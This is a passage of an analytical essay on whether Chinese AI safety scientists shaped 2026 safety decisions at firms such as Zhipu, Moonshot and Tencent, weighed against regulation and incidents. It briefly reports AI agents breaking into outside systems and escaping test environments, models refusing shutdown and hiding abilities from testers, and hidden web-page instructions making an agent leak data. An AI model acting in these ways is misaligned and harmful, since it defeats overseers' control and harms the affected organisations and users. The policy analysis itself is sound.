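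On the fourth premise, the signatories clearly speak up in public. In a December 2025 lecture, Zhang Ya-Qin said that the threat of AI misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had risen from "low" to "medium". He also warned of models that deceive and of agents whose mistakes set off further mistakes, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. But he expected fully autonomous general AI to take another 15 to 20 years, which gives a company little reason to hurry. There is also no public record of an outside signatory making a specific request of any Chinese frontier company, such as asking ByteDance to test the next Doubao model before its release.

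Yaqiu Wang argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that the debate is quiet because the state controls it, not because people agree. This may explain the silence, since a scientist who thinks public criticism is risky would object in private, where outsiders would not hear it. The lack of recorded objections is therefore weaker evidence against the ties influencing companies, though it is not evidence that they do.

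If an observer is 90% sure of the first premise and gives the others 80%, 40%, 50% and 30%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that an outside scientist changed a particular decision is about 4%. These figures are rough judgements, and splitting an argument into many steps can make almost any conclusion look unlikely. The chance is also higher across several decisions. If five companies each made one unrelated decision, the chance that a scientist changed at least one of them would be just under 20%.

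The 30% for the last premise depends on how well other causes explain the same decisions.

### What else was pressing on the companies

| Date in 2026 | Outside event | Company decision |
|---|---|---|
| February–March | Chinese agencies warn about the AI agent OpenClaw; CAICT adds frontier risks to its safety benchmark | |
| May | Regulators issue guidelines on AI agents | |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; Xi Jinping calls for human control of AI; planners promise a faster AI law | |
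| August | Moonshot's Kimi K3 gets around the limits of a British test environment | Zhipu holds back the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| September | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | |
| October | | Moonshot releases a model trained without cyberattack material |
| November | Planners describe the duties that the law will put on developers | Tencent launches Hy4 and promises a system card |

**Content rules and state testing.** The rules on what chatbots may say are the oldest of these pressures. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues in its *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that Chinese developers worry most about breaking such rules, because a violation over politically sensitive content can endanger their future business. That would explain why a small safety team spends its time on forbidden topics, but not why Moonshot removed material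 on cyberattacks three years after the generative AI rules came in.

But companies that need regulators' approval for their chatbots have good reason to pay attention to regulators' other concerns. State bodies have been testing for more than forbidden topics. In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low and nine as medium, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The other two presumably did worse. CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, so they put little public pressure on any one company.

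In February 2026 CAICT extended its benchmark to deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. *AI Safety in China* notes that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities were building a safety benchmark in July, with data leaks and hallucinations among their concerns. State testing is a plausible cause of the changes at both Zhipu and DeepSeek, whose ties to the scientists differ greatly. Neither company has said that it acted because of a test.

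TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is already showing signs of speeding up its own progress through recursive self-improvement. It describes reported cases of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into outside systems to get a better score. It also says that people can strip the safeguards from open models, and that developers can't then repair every copy.

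The framework warned about loss of control before version 3.0, although Thorbecke writes that 3.0 adds this risk. The 2024 version said that future AI might copy itself and seek power, and the 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its principles, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). So the warning alone can't explain why companies acted in 2026 and not earlier. The bigger change is that TC260 now supports the warning with reported incidents.

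The dates also limit what Framework 3.0 can explain. TC260 published it on 14 September, exactly a month after Zhipu announced its delay. Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks on 10 September, which was also after Zhipu's announcement. Zhipu might have known what the framework would contain, because TC260 drafted it with companies as well as research institutes. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the institutions involved, both specialists in cyberspace, but none of the companies. Moonshot and Tencent acted after the framework came out, so it could have influenced them.

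The framework isn't binding. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies, and that following it can earn users' trust. Regulators' scrutiny or users' trust would each give a company a reason to act before any law required it to.

Planned legislation is one possible explanation. China still has no national AI law, as Caixin noted on 4 November. A recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new binding duties for developers, according to another issue of *AI Safety in China*. On 31 July, two weeks before Zhipu's delay, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said it would speed up work on an AI law, ITHome reported.

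On 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, gave more detail about the plan. It includes safety standards for a model's whole life cycle and would require developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Developers would also get transition periods and *regulatory sandboxes*, in which they can try things out under looser rules, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Tencent launched Hy4 the next day. It can't have produced an 81-page report in one day, but it could have expected such a disclosure duty since July.

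According to Sina Finance's report of the briefing (2026), Wang also explained why the state was acting, citing several AI safety incidents around the world that year and a Chinese model that had helped deal with one of them. The model was almost certainly GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. Wang's explanation is the most direct evidence of motive for any of these causes, though it concerns the government's motive rather than the companies'. Wang is not reported to have mentioned the scientists' statements.

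**Incidents with AI agents.** OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China, caused the first scare of the year. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions were risky. In mid-March the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide to "safe lobster farming", a reference to the agent's nickname, and the phrase soon had more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. Thirteen Chinese companies had signed commitments on agent safety in early February, so they were already concerned about it before the March warnings.

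Incidents with the most advanced models followed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. ifeng reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Two months later, Moonshot decided to limit the next version's hacking ability.

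For Moonshot, this sequence explains the decision better than a former teacher's influence does. The incident involved Moonshot's own model, happened shortly before the decision, and was embarrassing. The decision only partly addresses the incident, because removing cyberattack material from the training data makes a model less able to leave a test environment but doesn't stop it from trying.

Zhipu said it delayed the model because its hacking ability had grown faster than expected. That may well be true, but the scientists could still have influenced the decision, because a chief executive who had signed the Beijing red lines may have been readier to treat a dangerous ability as a reason to wait. However, Moonshot also acted on its model's hacking ability, though nobody from the company had signed any such statement.

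**Competitors and foreign-trained staff.** American developers were publishing system cards and restricting access to their models that were best at hacking before the Chinese companies did either. Zhipu's use of selected security partners looks like a short version of the American practice. After Zhipu acted in August, its Chinese competitors also had a local example to follow, and each may have worried about being the only company without a safety measure to announce. Simple copying is less likely because each company chose a different measure.

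People who have worked abroad can bring such practices with them. Yao Shunyu came to Tencent from OpenAI, where system cards were routine, and Tencent published the fullest card of any Chinese company less than a year after he took charge of its models. His time at OpenAI explains this at least as well as his studies in the Yao Class do. But he was also in charge when Tencent made its "ship early" release in August. And DeepSeek hired an outside assessor even though it relies heavily on researchers who have never studied or worked abroad.

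Competition can also work against safety. When American executives called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, wrote about not trusting Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone. A Chinese company would find it much harder to echo an American call for restraint than to copy an American system card, which would cause it little trouble at home.

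Stock-exchange rules do not explain the timing of the changes well. Zhipu has had to answer to Hong Kong investors since January 2026, but it released GLM-5.2 in June without a similar delay. Tencent and Alibaba have been listed for many years, and DeepSeek and Moonshot were still private. Companies planning to list might want a clean record to show investors, though none has given that as a reason.

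Demand from foreign users doesn't explain why the companies made several decisions in one autumn, because it grew gradually and most people who download open weights pay the developer nothing. Foreign users do matter more to these companies every year, and a bank or hospital abroad may want safety results before it uses a Chinese model. ifeng cites a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face in which Chinese open models made up 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, ahead of American models with 15.8%.

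Better models and a run of incidents probably explain the timing best, with the prospect of legislation adding to the pressure on the later companies. Thorbecke similarly sees pressure from debates abroad about extinction and, increasingly, from the government at home. Thorbecke's domestic examples are Framework 3.0 and the November plan, but both came too late to influence Zhipu, and the plan also came after Moonshot's release. The dates better fit Thorbecke's broader argument that the party dislikes anything it can't control, and so has its own reasons to restrain autonomous machines even while officials mock American fears.

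DeepSeek may have changed less than the others. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek was already testing its models internally for frontier risks without publishing the results. If so, hiring an outside assessor made its existing testing more credible, and whoever started that testing deserves more of the credit.

### Whether the companies influence the scientists

Companies can also use their ties to influence scientists, because they have the data, computing power and well-paid jobs for graduates that universities need. A professor who depends on a company's computers may avoid criticising the company even if nobody asks him to. Tang Jie's shares in Zhipu give him a much larger and more obvious interest in that company's success.

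Policy work also connects scientists and companies. Xue Lan's institute and Alibaba jointly wrote *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft report on governing AI in China and the world. It discusses AI's potential to drive industry before problems of ethics, order and safety. Alibaba thus helped write advice about rules that would apply to it. This doesn't show that Alibaba softened the text, because the Chinese government also puts development first, and a university institute might have done the same by itself.

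Zhang Ya-Qin is a good test case because his institute opened its laboratory with ByteDance in October 2024, between two of the statements he signed. The statements he later signed in Shanghai and London made stricter demands on developers than earlier ones. If the money had made him more cautious, he would probably have stopped signing or signed weaker texts. But a company might not mind strict statements if they applied equally to all developers and nobody enforced them.

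Company resources have a clearer effect on which questions scientists study, as with the reasoning research at Zhang's laboratory. Joint research can also serve safety. Tsinghua and Ant Group, for example, published a security framework for OpenClaw that covers five layers of the agent's life cycle, according to *AI Safety in China*. But Ant had a commercial reason to solve that problem. A partner company would be much less receptive to a professor who wanted to measure how well its unreleased model helps with biological weapons.

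Any softening by companies is hard to separate from the caution that Wang attributes to state control. For example, Fu Ying's defence of open models suits the companies that publish them, but it also suits the government, and she may simply believe it.

### Advising the state

The scientists can also influence companies indirectly, by advising the government on rules that companies must follow. Xue Lan is the best placed to do this because he advises the State Council. Singer and colleagues note that his institute at Tsinghua has also recommended how China should govern AI. According to Tsinghua University, Yao chairs the institute's academic committee and Zhang Ya-Qin is a member, so three of the leading signatories have a formal role at the institute.

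Chinese officials often get policy ideas through academics, because academics offer technical knowledge and news of what other countries are doing. But an adviser with access to officials has no authority over their decisions. Xue's advice to the State Council isn't public, so outsiders have to look for his ideas in what the government later does.

The 2021 norms from Xue's committee, for example, called for human control. Xi used nearly the same words in Shanghai in July 2026, and TC260 wrote them into the principles of Framework 3.0. The norms came first, but the similar wording is weak evidence that they influenced the later statements. Fu Ying had already helped develop principles calling for controllable AI in 2019, and a ruling party that wants to control most things probably would have wanted to control AI without a professor's suggestion. Lee also observes that the phrase "human control"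 doesn't specify who should have control.

Appointments are better evidence. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, one of CnAISDA's leaders. The signatory Wei Kai is a vice-chair. Zhou and Wei help write standards for every developer in China.

At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. A few days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year, which were closer to everyday problems, including agents, guardrails, chatbots that imitate people, and personal data protection. None was specifically about biological weapons or self-improving models, so even a sympathetic chair has to work within an agenda that other people largely set.

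The idea of extreme risk has nevertheless reached higher levels of the Chinese political system. Sheehan (2024) found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the subject had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained tied to competition and technological progress. That July, the party's leadership had called for a system to supervise AI safety. An expert told the China Media Project that this was the first time a document at that level had treated AI safety as a matter of public safety rather than content control. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary included the phrase "unprecedented risks".

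The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the framework's second version as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. That version added the misuse of AI for biological and nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers take it as the journal's own view. The warning came after the companies' main decisions, so it can't have caused them.

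Legal scholars have also taken up the idea. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants its model AI law to require developers to monitor and prevent disasters from loss of control. Another group, at the China University of Political Science and Law, has called for accountability for extreme risks. Neither group writes the actual law, but if the NDRC borrowed from their proposals, the norms could reach companies even if no IDAIS signatory had spoken to an official.

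Singer and colleagues are cautious about how much influence the scientists have at home. They argue that the government backs CnAISDA mainly to gain a voice in international discussions, and that the scientists remain a minority in a policy community devoted to growth. In June 2025, they proposed the next month's World AI Conference as an early test of whether concrete commitments would follow. The new company pledge was announced there, but it was voluntary. They also predicted that a major incident could quickly turn attention back to risk, and Wang Ruomeng's explanation suggests that roughly this happened in 2026.

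Lee is more sceptical. In Lee's account, the Ministry of State Security and the CAC want control, while the NDRC and the industry ministry want speed. The people who worry about frontier risks have far less authority than any of these bodies. The state's plan for spreading AI through the economy sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces using fake videos to stir up the public.

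Some of those officials may also think they can manage without safety tests. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) sums up the likely response in Beijing to a rogue AI as pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. These measures would not stop a copy of an open-weight model from running abroad.

Lee's ranking of the institutions is convincing, but weaker groups can still shape the details of what stronger ones do. Security officials who have decided to prevent loss of control need someone to tell them what to test for, and the scientists are among the few people in China who can. It may also matter that the NDRC, which Lee says favours speed, is now speaking for the planned law. This could mean that a powerful ministry has taken up safety, or that the law will be lenient with developers. The promised transition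 periods and sandboxes suggest leniency.

Even so, scientists' influence through government probably matters more than any company tie except Zhipu's. Suppose an outside scientist has a 4% chance of changing one decision at a company through a tie, and a 2% chance of shaping a rule that changes one decision at each of nine companies. On average, the company tie would change 0.04 decisions and the rule 0.18. A rule also reaches companies such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, where no signatory has a documented tie, and it doesn't depend on a founder's goodwill. But a rule takes longer, and officials may remove the parts that would cost companies the most.

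In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), Kyle Chan suggests how that could change. He argues that Chinese leaders came to see climate change as China's own problem in the late 2000s, and that AI safety likewise needs to become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. Xue and Yao can make that case more easily than an American can, although having signed the IDAIS statements alongside foreigners may sometimes make it harder for them.

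The draft law will be a better test of the scientists' influence than the frameworks. A general duty to keep AI under control would be little evidence of it, because the party wants that anyway. A requirement that developers filter dangerous biology out of the training data of open models, as proposed in the London statement, would be much stronger evidence, especially if the companies had lobbied against it.
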